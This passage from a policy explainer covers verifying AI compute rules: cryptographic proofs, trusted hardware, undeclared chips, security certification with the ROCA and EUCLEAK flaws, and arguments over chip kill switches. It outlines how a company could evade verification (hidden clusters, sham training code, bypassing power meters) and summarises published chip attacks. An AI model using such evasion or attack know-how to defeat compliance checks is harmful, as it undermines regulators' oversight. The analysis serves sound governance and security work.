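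Preparing and proving one answer from the small model took about 103 times as long as producing it, so Song suggests proving at most 1 per cent of answers. The method covers only inference and comes from a preprint by one independent researcher. Extending it to training would also require error limits for the backward pass and the weight updates.

### Choosing between the methods

The costs below come from different experiments and give only a rough comparison. Those for TEEs are from the benchmark by Asad and Grunseid.

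| | Zero-knowledge proofs | Re-execution | TEEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Roughly 20 to 1,000 times the original work for inference, and 1,000 to 11,000 times for LoRA steps | About 1 per cent of the run in the example above, plus storage and a trusted cluster | 1 to 3 per cent of output speed, or 10 to 13 per cent of training speed |
| Required trust | The cryptography and the proof software | Whoever secures the cluster, and the tests for forged records | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever can open the server |
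| Secrecy | Strong if the proof masks its values | The weights and data must enter the trusted cluster | Strong until someone breaks the hardware |
| Maturity | Prototypes for inference and fine-tuning | Tests on small models, with forgery still an open problem | On sale, but vulnerable to the server's owner |

Re-execution looks like the most realistic way to check a large training run, if the two sides can agree on a trusted cluster. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit occasional, on-demand audits where secrecy matters more than speed. A regulator could use them to check narrow claims, such as a checkpoint's score on a safety test. TEEs add by far the least overhead, but they are a poor choice when the company under inspection owns the servers.

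### Tying the computation to the chips

A proof that a computation is correct doesn't show which chips did it or how much work they did. Song says that FlashProve-Next shows only that the provider holds a valid record, not which GPU produced it. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a model's official size but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller computation. The proof is still valid, and the provider can use the spare chip time for something else.

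This matters because the company in Malaysia could hide a forbidden run by overstating how much chip time it spent on a harmless model. Baker and colleagues therefore combine re-execution with outside measurements. The regulator could use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the data centre did, then compare that with the total for the declared jobs. Devices on the network cables could also record the data passing between chips for comparison with the declared job. Baker and colleagues consider both approaches plausible but expect that states could get around them until researchers have done much more development and testing.

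## What can cryptography not settle?

Suppose the company in Malaysia sends the regulator a valid zero-knowledge proof. It shows that an agreed program, run on a committed training record, counts 10^25 operations. The regulator wanted to know whether the company had trained any model above 10^26. To conclude from the proof that it had not, the regulator has to believe that the record describes real training, that there are no other records, and that the program counts what the rule means by "trained".

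A proof can be valid while the claim it supports is false, and a true claim may be too narrow to show compliance. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore offer "proofs of well-defined computational statements", which an auditor uses as one input in judging compliance.

### Computation that nobody declared

Suppose the company owns 10,000 chips but lists only 8,000 in its inventory. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing chips could perform

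2,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations a year

That rate is 40 per cent of an assumed peak of 10^15 operations a second, and it may be too low. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about 50 per cent of a chip's peak, and in one estimate they put an H100's peak at 1.98 × 10^15. With those figures, the missing chips could perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations a year.

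Even at the lower rate, the missing chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in less than five months. They would need four years to reach 10^26 alone, but the company could reach it sooner by also using spare time on the declared chips. To allow for such combinations, Baker and colleagues suggest that the regulator set the limit for each kind of violation at half the overall limit. The missing chips would reach half of 10^26 in about two years.

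Better proofs for the other 8,000 chips do not change any of these figures. A commitment also cannot show that the company handed over all its records.

### False data in a sound proof

A proof program takes its inputs as given. If a technician resets the counter that fills a company's operation log, the company can still produce a valid proof that the log's entries add up to less than 10^26, even though the total is wrong.

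Training code can also be a sham. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that simply copies finished weights out of the training data. The company could honestly prove that it ran this code on this data. As a defence, they suggest that the regulator accept only code with the structure of ordinary training:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

The gradients measure how the model's error on a batch of data changes with each weight, and *u* is a short, simple formula. This gives a forger far fewer options but doesn't rule out new attacks.

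Some checks depend on inputs from outside any computer, such as a laboratory result or an expert's opinion. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general method can verify such checks in zero knowledge, even if the verifier does far more work than usual. In one example, a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes every test at a laboratory. Anyone can send molecules to the laboratory, and nobody can predict the results.

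A lying company could pick a molecule at random, run the same proof program an honest company would, and give it invented results showing that the molecule passes every test. Its messages would look the same as if the molecule had really passed. The verifier can expose the lie only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, and it can't ask without knowing the molecule's structure. So any general method that reliably catches liars also has a real chance of revealing an honest company's secret.

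A regulator would face the same problem if a rule required experts to find a model's answers harmless and the company wanted to keep those answers secret. Chiesa and colleagues show how to avoid this by having the laboratory or expert sign each result. The company then proves in zero knowledge that it holds signed results that satisfy the rule. However, the signer sees the secret, and the regulator has to trust it to sign only genuine results and protect its key. Signed power readings can also be incomplete, because if the company runs a second cable around the meter, the meter will measure only part of the electricity.

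### Rules too vague to program

Somebody has to write a rule as a program before anyone can prove compliance with it. This is difficult even for a limit on the number of operations used in training. Training software often recalculates intermediate results because that is faster than fetching them from memory. The chip performs those operations twice, but the usual formula for a model's training compute counts them once. A company near the limit could therefore exceed it under one count but not the other.

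For other rules, there is no obvious program that could check compliance. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule against developing a model further while it poses "unmanageable security risks". A regulator could replace that phrase with a maximum score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and the company could prove its model's score. The proof would not show that the test measures the danger, or that a model with a low score is safe. The regulator could instead ask experts to judge the model, but it would then need signed judgements from experts both sides trust.

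### Keys in the wrong hands

A dishonest owner doesn't have to extract a chip's key if the chip's designer is on its side.

In an agreement between rival states, the designer could sign firmware that reports false totals, and every signature and attestation would still be valid. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's key and giving the verifier authority to approve firmware. That protects the verifier, but the verifier could then approve firmware that copies the owner's data.

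Whoever keeps the list of approved hashes has similar power. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) discusses an agency that uses AI to assess grant applications, and an auditor who checks the agency's system against such a list. If the agency also maintains the list, it has a conflict of interest, so the paper recommends an independent keeper. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival states produce the list together by simulating an approved boot on hardware that keeps the owner's code private. Both solutions depend on an institution or a machine that the two sides already trust.

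### Secrets in the permitted answers

A zero-knowledge proof still gives the regulator an answer, and that answer may be valuable. Suppose the company admits that its largest run used between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and the regulator may ask as often as it likes whether the figure is above some number. By halving the range on a logarithmic scale each time, the regulator could find the size of the run to within half a per cent after ten answers. Every proof would have worked as designed, but the regulator would have learned a figure that a competitor would want.

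Nobody could realistically steal a model through yes-or-no answers. Each answer contains at most one bit, so a million of them would hold at most 125 kilobytes, while the weights might take up a terabyte. The answers are more likely to reveal short secrets, such as the size of a run or whether the company used a particular source of data.

Limiting the questions helps, but the company and the regulator want different limits. The company wants to see every question in advance to check that none is a disguised attempt at spying. Baker and colleagues warn that seeing the questions may also help it find a way to pass the tests while breaking the rule. Human inspectors who improvise tests would be harder to fool, but they would have to see more of the company's secrets.

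### What three proposals ask of cryptography

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could get access to chips' activities "in a zero-knowledge manner", by which they mean without leaking sensitive information. A FlexHEG processor beside each chip would do the checking, so the secrecy would come from tamper-proof hardware and would not require a zero-knowledge proof. The phrase leaves unstated the assumptions that the processor's key stays secret, that both sides trust its design, and that someone has defined a forbidden workload precisely enough for the processor to detect it. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge much of this elsewhere, warning that an owner with an extracted key could fake a chip's location, that many of the methods will be hard to defend against a determined state, and that the science of testing models is still young.

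Harack and colleagues dispute the common view that digital verification is harder than physical verification, noting that the internet already depends on worldwide verification systems, thanks to "the remarkable abilities of modern cryptography". But a bank guards its website's key because a thief could use it to rob customers, while the company in Malaysia might profit from misusing its chips' keys. A website's certificate also shows only that a browser has reached the bank's site, not that the bank is solvent. Harack and colleagues don't base their argument on this comparison. Their scheme for data centres needs new verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, and they write that all verification tools are imperfect and often have to be combined.

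The boldest wording is in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which quotes a survey's conclusion that zero-knowledge proofs ensure "the verifiability and security of machine learning models". It suggests that such attestations could be "the technical basis for compliance verification" among states. A proof can make a declared computation verifiable, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights or the model from giving dangerous answers. A treaty based on proofs would also need complete declarations and rules that every state interprets the same way. The paper does treat proofs as only one layer of a defence that also includes hardware attestation.

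Three proposals are too few to show whether researchers commonly overestimate cryptography. All three combine it with something else, and the first two discuss several of the gaps.

### What the other layers add

That combination is the best answer to the objections above. Inspectors can count chips, sensors can measure undeclared work, and employees can report what the records leave out. Access can also replace a technical method. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models to answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. A verifier would check the cables without needing to see any code.

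Baker and colleagues work out such a combination in most detail, in a working paper from July 2025. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work really happened, checking that it obeys the rules, finding undeclared work on known chips, and finding undeclared chips. They then propose six layers, each meant to cover all four tasks in its own way:

- security features built into AI chips
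- taps on the network cables between chips
- power meters and other sensors, combined with re-execution
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The table sets these layers against the five gaps.

| Gap | What technical layers can do | What people can do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared computation | Compare sensor and network data with declared jobs; track chips from the factory; make chips refuse unlicensed work | Builders, suppliers and engineers can report a hidden cluster | Chips sold before tracking began; small amounts of hidden work |
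| False data | Repeat random segments; test for sham code and data | Engineers can notice that a record doesn't match their work | New kinds of forgery |
| Vague rules | Run whatever test the rule specifies | Experts can judge hard cases | Whether the rule serves its purpose |
| Keys in the wrong hands | Take sample chips apart; use separate monitoring devices that both sides have inspected | Hardware engineers can report a backdoor | A design that rivals trust |
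| Revealing answers | Let only short results leave a trusted cluster | Both sides can agree which questions interviewers may ask | Repeated questions, and leaks from the extra layers |

The layers help least with vague rules. Baker and colleagues call writing good rules an open challenge and leave it outside their scope.

A verification system is only about as strong as its weakest check, since a cheat will choose the violation that is easiest to hide. Suppose a regulator would catch a false training record 90 per cent of the time but a hidden cluster only 20 per cent of the time. A company that wants to cheat will hide a cluster. If the regulator then replaces re-execution with perfect proofs, it will catch nearly all false training records, but the company's risk of getting caught will stay at 20 per cent. The regulator would do better to spend the money on looking for hidden chips.

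Human sources are particularly useful here because people have to install, power and use the 2,000 hidden chips. If 50 people know about the cluster and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. If the company needs only ten people, the chance falls to 18 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Baker and colleagues worry that AI will reduce the number of people involved in AI development. To protect whistleblowers, they propose that many employees regularly visit an office run by the verifier, so that a visit doesn't draw attention.

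The technical layers are less ready. A network tap that reads 100 GB a second would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so taps could keep only samples. Taps also can't read traffic encrypted by confidential computing unless the company shares its keys, so a feature of one layer can disable another.

Power meters also leave a wide margin for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that readings from Nvidia A100 chips might not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, or 5.9 per cent under the strictest conditions they considered. If the lower figure also held for the company's 8,000 declared chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, it would leave room for about 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations a year, which is more than the EU's threshold.

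The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but Baker and colleagues consider their reliability unclear. The six layers are also only "largely independent". For example, a company that shares its secret with only a few loyal employees weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

### Questions to ask of a proposal

When a proposal says that a fact will be "cryptographically verified", a reader can ask:

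- What exact statement does the proof establish, and could a programmer write the rule that way?
- Who produced the input data, and who would notice if it were false?
- How does the verifier know that the list of chips is complete, and how much could missing chips compute before anyone found them?
- Who can sign reports, approve firmware and revoke keys, and would any of them gain from cheating?
- What does each answer reveal, and how many questions may the verifier ask?
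- Has anyone built the system at the necessary scale? *Beyond Training* (2026) rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as still requiring research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them.
- What will the verifier do if a proof fails or never arrives? Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Without such a plan, a company that can't prove its claim can blame a software fault and carry on.

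## Could security certification work for governance hardware?

A buyer who can't test a security product can ask for a certificate, which shows that an independent laboratory has examined the product against written requirements. A treaty or an export rule could require this certificate for governance hardware, so that regulators would not have to judge each chip design themselves.

### What a certificate asserts

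The main international framework is the Common Criteria. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, catalogues how its evaluations go wrong, drawing partly on experience in one American laboratory from 2019 to 2021. An evaluation has four steps:

1. The vendor writes a security target, which states which parts of the product are under evaluation and what they claim to do.
2. The vendor usually bases it on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for a category such as firewalls or smart cards.
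3. An accredited laboratory sets up the product by following the vendor's instructions, tests it and looks for vulnerabilities.
4. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

Many countries grade the depth of the whole evaluation with an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. Another scale, AVA_VAN, grades the search for vulnerabilities from 1 to 5. The United States has dropped EALs and requires each product to match a protection profile exactly.

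The certificate means that a named version, in a particular configuration, met the requirements in its security target. It does not cover the next version or anything the vendor left out of the target. A vendor can also exclude threats by assuming they won't occur. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a version of Windows that earned EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. An AI chip could similarly be certified on the assumption that its owner is honest, which would make the certificate useless to a regulator.

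The EU adopted a Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, in 2024 to replace its members' national schemes, and it took effect in February 2025. As adopted, it has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on the AVA_VAN grade. Certificates normally last up to five years, and vendors must keep dealing with vulnerabilities during that time. But as Patel points out, the scheme still certifies a named version.

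### Cryptographic modules and payment terminals

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and use them. NIST, the US standards agency, issued it in 2019, and its transition plan ended the active status of certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 in September 2026. The physical requirements rise over four levels:

| Level | Physical protection |
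|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any direction, and protection against fault injection |

A location-reporting chip would need something close to FIPS 140 level 4. Even then, the certificate would not show that the chip's reports are true, because the standard covers how a module protects its keys, not the accuracy of the data it signs with them.

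Payment terminals are a closer match because a dishonest shopkeeper or a thief can take one apart in private. The card industry therefore writes its rules for attackers who have the device. Its approvals also expire, which pushes old designs out of use. But certified devices have failed here too. Patel recounts how researchers defeated a certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line.

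### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack by assigning points for five factors. The table applies the Common Criteria's general scale to a hypothetical case in which experts spend a year finding a flaw in an AI chip whose design is public, then give a technician the tools to repeat the attack.

| Factor | Range of points | Finding the flaw | Attacking the next chip |
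|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 19 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 29 | 7 |

An attack with a total score of 25 or more is beyond the strongest class of attacker on the scale, and one with a total below 10 is within reach of the weakest. The general method scores the work of finding a flaw and the work of using it together, so this chip would pass at the highest level even though a technician could break one chip a day. Smart-card evaluators score the two stages separately but then add the scores. The rules for payment terminals also set a minimum score for the second stage alone. Governance hardware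 would need such a minimum because an owner may want to attack thousands of chips.

An attacker who owns the hardware also scores no points for access, and none for knowledge of the design if it is public. The remaining factors are time, expertise and equipment, all of which a state can buy.

### ROCA: weak keys in certified chips

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, computers and login tokens. In January 2017 researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that its software library generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and signing. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and the method is safe only if nobody can work out the primes from their product. A sound generator picks the primes at random, but Infineon's built each one from a formula:

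p = j × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a fixed number that anyone can calculate, so only *j* and *a* were secret. An attacker guesses *a* and then uses a known technique to find *j*. A 2,048-bit key requires 2^34 guesses, or about 17 billion, according to slides by Ansper (2017).

The computing needed to break such a key cost $20,000 to $40,000 to rent, or $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key, according to *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017). The attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the device. The flaw had been in certified products since at least 2012, some of which were certified at EAL5 or above. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices.

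Janovsky and colleagues later used software to search the public certification records. They linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16, though a reference doesn't prove that a product was vulnerable. Their account also shows that users struggled to tell whether they were affected. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation sent EU members a warning that named two products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library. The government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards.

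*ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a commentary on RSA.com, explains that the evaluators missed the flaw because certification covered whether Infineon had implemented its prime generator securely, but not whether the generator's method was sound. The researchers found the flaw by studying the statistics of a large number of keys, without opening a chip or seeing its code. A laboratory could have run the same test if the requirements had included it. Bernstein and colleagues (2013) had already given a warning by factoring 184 RSA keys from government smart cards whose makers advertised their certifications.

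### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published a side-channel attack on another part of Infineon's library. An ECDSA signature involves dividing by a secret random number, *k*, and anyone who learns *k* can calculate the private key, as the PlayStation 3 case showed. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the time Infineon's chips took for each step of this division depended on the numbers involved. The chips disguised *k* by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was only 32 bits long, so an attacker could try all 4 billion possibilities.

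Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a popular login token. He opened it, held an electromagnetic probe over the chip for a few minutes while it signed messages, and calculated the key from the recordings in about a day. He thinks €10,000 of equipment would be enough.

The flaw had survived 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at AVA_VAN 4 or 5. Infineon had a corrected library within about three months of his report, but most of the affected chips cannot be updated once they are in use. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some certified products needed new software and a new certificate.

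Unlike Roche, the laboratories can read a product's source code. He had to work out the algorithm from its electromagnetic signals, practising on a programmable card with a similar chip, and the project took two years with long breaks. Evaluators probably missed the flaw partly because they look mainly for known kinds of attack. Roche found no earlier published side-channel attack on this algorithm, and some cryptographers considered it safe. The 80 evaluations may also have involved far fewer than 80 separate searches, since a laboratory can build on earlier results when a library has hardly changed.

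### Do higher levels mean safer products?

ROCA and EUCLEAK are famous because certification failed, so they don't show how well it usually works. Janovsky and colleagues looked at the whole public record and matched 3,114 known vulnerabilities to 362 certified products. Products with a higher EAL did not have noticeably fewer vulnerabilities (the correlation was −0.02), but their vulnerabilities tended to be less severe (−0.28). The correlations with AVA_VAN level were slightly stronger, at −0.08 for number and −0.34 for severity.

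This is weak evidence that deeper evaluation helps. Most products at the higher levels are smart cards and similar chips, which are much simpler than an operating system, so the type of product might explain the difference. The figures also leave out unpublished flaws.

### A protection profile for a location-reporting chip

Suppose a regulator wanted certified chips for the delay checks in Malaysia. Its protection profile might include the following:

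| Part | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Product | The AI chip, its root of trust and the firmware that signs replies; landmark servers need their own evaluation |
| Assets | Each chip's private key, the signing firmware and the owner's confidential data |
| Attackers | An owner with thousands of chips and a state laboratory; a manufacturer or verifier that wants a backdoor |
| Security functions | Create the key inside the chip and never release it; sign the verifier's nonce; run in a time that doesn't depend on the key; reject old or unsigned firmware; erase the key if someone opens the package |
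| Tests | Attack real chips, then measure the cost of attacking one more; study keys and signatures from thousands of chips |
| Updates | Several named parties approve each one; urgent fixes go out before the laboratory has finished its review |
| Response to a break | Report it within days, list every affected chip, and rely on inspections until the owner has repaired or replaced them |

Studying keys from thousands of chips should expose a flaw like ROCA, and measuring the time of every operation that uses a secret should expose one like EUCLEAK. Neither test would find a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

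The cost of attacking one more chip matters most. If AI chips had a flaw like EUCLEAK and a technician needed 15 minutes to record the signals from each chip, ten technicians could collect the data needed to extract 10,000 keys in about six weeks. The profile should therefore state a minimum cost per chip, and the laboratory should measure that cost on several more chips after breaking the first.

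Patel warns that laboratories often can't trigger the failures they need to test, so they test a special version supplied by the vendor. For tamper protection, it would be better to buy finished chips at random and destroy them in testing. Twenty chips at $30,000 each would cost $600,000. That is a lot for a laboratory, since a typical evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in total, but little for a company that sells such chips by the thousand.

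The update rule is meant to solve a problem that Patel describes. When a vendor releases a security fix, customers can install it and lose the certified version, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. A profile could give the fixed version provisional approval for, say, 90 days while the laboratory examines the changes. Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept an update only when enough members of a group named in advance have approved it. This makes it harder for one party to insert a backdoor, but if the group includes rivals, a member that had found a flaw might delay the fix to keep exploiting the flaw. Requiring approval from any three of five members would be safer than requiring all five.

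To respond quickly to a break, the regulator also needs to know which components are in which chips. *Chain of trust (2024)*, a study of links between certificates, found that more than 10 per cent of all Common Criteria products depend on about a dozen chips. Without a list of the products that share a component, a regulator may learn late that a product is affected, as Estonia did.

### What the existing schemes lack

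A better protection profile can treat the hardware's owner as the attacker, as the rules for payment terminals partly do, but it can't make rival states trust each other's laboratories. More than thirty countries recognise Common Criteria certificates, but China is not among them, and members limit the depth of evaluation they accept from one another. American and Chinese regulators would be unlikely to rely on each other's laboratories to confirm that a chip has no backdoor.

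Each side could instead have its own laboratory evaluate the chip, and accept it only if both laboratories pass it. Both laboratories would need the full design, which would help their governments attack the chip as well as check it. The manufacturer might also refuse to show its most valuable designs to a rival state, which is an argument for putting the security functions in a small separate part with a public design.

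Such a part would also reduce delays from certification. Evaluations take months to years, while Nvidia now releases new data-centre chips roughly every year. If a chip is useful for frontier development for about three years, a one-year evaluation that began at launch would use up a third of that time. Manufacturers could start the evaluation before launch, or certify the security part once and use it in several generations. Smart-card makers already reuse certified chips this way, but ROCA illustrates the risk that a flaw in the shared part would affect every generation that contained it.

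Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason not to search too hard for vulnerabilities. For governance hardware, the regulator could instead choose the laboratory and pay it with a fee collected from the manufacturer.

### Accredited export auditors

A certificate describes a design, so it can't show whether a particular company's chips are intact or where they are. Independent auditors accredited by BIS, the US export-control agency, could complement certification, though no such accreditation exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald favour such auditors because BIS has too few staff to check exports on its own, and the $450 million the administration requested for it for 2027 would not close the gap.

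The auditors would pick chips at random and follow their paperwork from the manufacturer to the data centre. They would also visit sites, compare serial numbers with export records, and check that exporters had investigated their customers. To do this well, they would need better records than BIS has now. Its export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it currently holds. BIS already requires some approved data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year, and it could extend that rule to others.

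During a visit, auditors could check that hardware matches its certificate by confirming that a chip's firmware is a certified version, inspecting its seals and sending a sample back to the laboratory. Patel recommends that certified products include a command that reports whether they are still in the approved configuration. On a governed chip, the root of trust would have to sign that report, since the owner might otherwise fake it.

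As with the laboratories, an exporter that could choose its auditor might choose a lenient one, so BIS should assign auditors or re-check a random share of their work. Auditors also get their authority from one government, which may suit American export controls, but a treaty would need inspectors whom both sides accept.

### Should a regulator rely on a certificate?

Certification would make designers write down who the attacker is and what the chip must withstand, which many governance proposals leave vague. It would also require testers to try to break every product at least once before sale, and laboratories that already know how to attack smart cards could do this work. The evaluation would probably catch common mistakes, such as missing signature checks or unprotected debug ports.

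Officials could stop scrutinizing a chip once it has a certificate. Patel describes how a laboratory finishes an evaluation knowing in detail what it tested thoroughly and what it barely tested, while buyers see only the word "certified". Much of that detail stays secret. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to certified products and found that several vendors had dismissed known vulnerabilities as outside the scope of the evaluation, giving their reasons only in unpublished documents. A manufacturer whose chip turned out to be weak could also point to its certificate to avoid blame.

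A regulator could reduce this danger by publishing the evaluation reports, except for details that would directly help an attacker, and by letting certificates expire after two or three years. It should also sell chips to outside researchers and pay them for any flaws they find, as Raspberry Pi did. Outside researchers found both ROCA and EUCLEAK in products that had already passed certification.

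## Why do security researchers object to kill switches and on-chip controls?

People debating on-chip controls often conflate three functions: reporting a chip's location, requiring a licence that somebody has to renew, and obeying a remote command to stop. Only the remote command is a kill switch in the full sense, a function that lets someone other than the operator disable the chip. A licence requirement comes close, because whoever signs the licences can stop a chip by refusing to sign the next one, while location reporting cannot stop a chip at all.

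| Power | What its holder can do | What someone with a stolen key could do | When a chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Learn roughly where a chip is | Make a chip seem to be somewhere else | Never |
| Renewable licence | Let a chip run for another period | Keep forbidden chips running | When its licence runs out |
| Remote disabling | Stop a chip at will | Stop every chip that obeys the key | At once |

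The fear that a thief could shut down the world's data centres therefore applies mainly to remote disabling. To stop chips that run on renewable licences, such as those with embedded authorization blocks, an attacker would have to destroy the signing key or keep the authorizer from using it. Owners would then have until their licences ran out to respond.

### The critics and their interests

In an April 2024 essay on chips that enforce licences, the security specialist Rohlf sets out conditions that such a chip would have to meet. He criticises the RAND and CNAS reports but also recommends them. Many proposals rest on the premise that larger models are more dangerous. Rohlf is sceptical of this and says people mostly assume it without data.

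One essay can't show what hardware-security researchers as a group think. Petrie and Aarne, who design such controls, describe many of the same weaknesses and still consider the controls worth developing. Much of the other criticism comes from organisations with a commercial or political stake.

In summer 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor (a hidden way into a system), as PC Gamer reported. Nvidia had made the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

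Nvidia denied this. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, written by chief security officer David Reber, argues that the company's chips don't have such functions and shouldn't. Neither China nor Nvidia is neutral, because China is a target of US export controls and Nvidia needs foreign customers to trust its products. Proposals to add a function don't show that existing chips have it, but outsiders can't fully confirm Nvidia's denial because the company publishes little about how its chips start up.

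Trade associations object mainly to cost and haste. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make exporters check whether smugglers have diverted their AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full feasibility review first. Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private, where it told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking was technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited by Newsroom America.

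Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, opposes the Chip Security Act on policy grounds and offers no test results. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds to critics in *The Chip Security Act*.

### A key that could stop many data centres

Nvidia mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and supercomputers, and a data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as AI developers. If one key controlled all those chips, a thief, a corrupt employee or a mistaken command could shut them all down at once.

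Intruders have exploited built-in access before. In 2004 and 2005, they took over the lawful-interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to calls by more than 100 people, including the prime minister.

One reply is to share the authority among several key holders. Suppose a stop command needs signatures from three of five key holders, and each key has an independent 10 per cent chance of being stolen. The chance that thieves get at least three keys is about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single key holder. The advantage shrinks if all five use the same signing device, because one flaw could then expose every key.

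Another reply is to have no shutdown command and let licences expire on the chip. An attack on the authorizer would then disable chips gradually. Suppose licences last 30 days, their expiry dates are spread evenly, and owners renew on the last day. If the authorizer couldn't sign anything for a week, about 23 per cent of the chips would stop. None would stop if owners always renewed more than a week early.

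These measures protect owners from thieves and accidents much better than from the authorizer. A government that is the only signer of licences can refuse to renew them for a whole country. Shared authorization helps only if the signers include the buyer's government, or somebody it trusts, and the others can't outvote that signer.

A control that reports on chips but cannot disable them removes the danger of a shutdown, but the reports may be worth stealing. Hoefer warns that tracking could "broadcast sensitive locations", and a complete list of a country's AI chips would interest a spy or a saboteur. An agency could reduce this risk by leaving detailed records with the companies and requesting only what it needs.

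### Added code and new flaws

Every control adds code or circuits to the chip, and these may contain mistakes. Rohlf points out that developers often write the software inside trusted execution environments in C, a programming language in which a small error can let an attacker overwrite memory. He also expects patching to be harder than usual because the chip is in an adversary's hands.

Added code can also endanger honest owners. If the code can stop a chip or read its memory, an intruder who takes over the code can do the same. Nvidia makes a version of this argument when it says companies should fix vulnerabilities, not create them.

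CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks would use the remote attestation already built into AI chips, so they would need only a software update and would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. James Petrie, who designed the embedded authorization blocks, likewise told Transformer that the key needed for location checks is already in Nvidia's processors. (Petrie works at the Future of Life Institute, which Transformer discloses is a donor to its publisher.)

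That answers the concern about hardware, but a software update can have flaws too. The harm a flaw can do depends on what the program can do. A program that can only have the chip sign a nonce gives an intruder far less power than one that can halt the chip. Nvidia's own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, is limited in this way. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it can report where a GPU is but can't disable it.

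Open designs also help, because outsiders can look for mistakes before an attacker exploits them, as they can with Fleet Intelligence's published code. Chips are harder to audit, because a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it.

Nvidia's 2025 statement defended monitoring software because it was optional and under the user's control. Nvidia later decided to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, which takes away the choice it had used to distinguish its software from a dangerous control. The decision doesn't contradict Nvidia's case against kill switches, since the software still can't stop a chip.

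### Owners who bypass the control

Rohlf thinks a chip that enforces licences must be nearly perfect to have lasting value against a state. He adds that licensing protects nothing unless every sufficiently powerful chip enforces it, because an adversary will use whichever chips are easiest to get.

Hoefer similarly argues that location tracking would make lawful companies pay for the system and deal with its false alarms, while smugglers would disable it or route its signals through other computers. Measuring signal delay would expose most of this rerouting, but it would not detect a copied key or a chip that never connects.

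Supporters can answer that controls don't have to be perfect to deter cheating, and that making cheating unprofitable is much easier when the cheater is a smuggling company than when it is a state. Rohlf's standard allows for this, because he says the cost of an attack should ideally grow in proportion to the number of chips.

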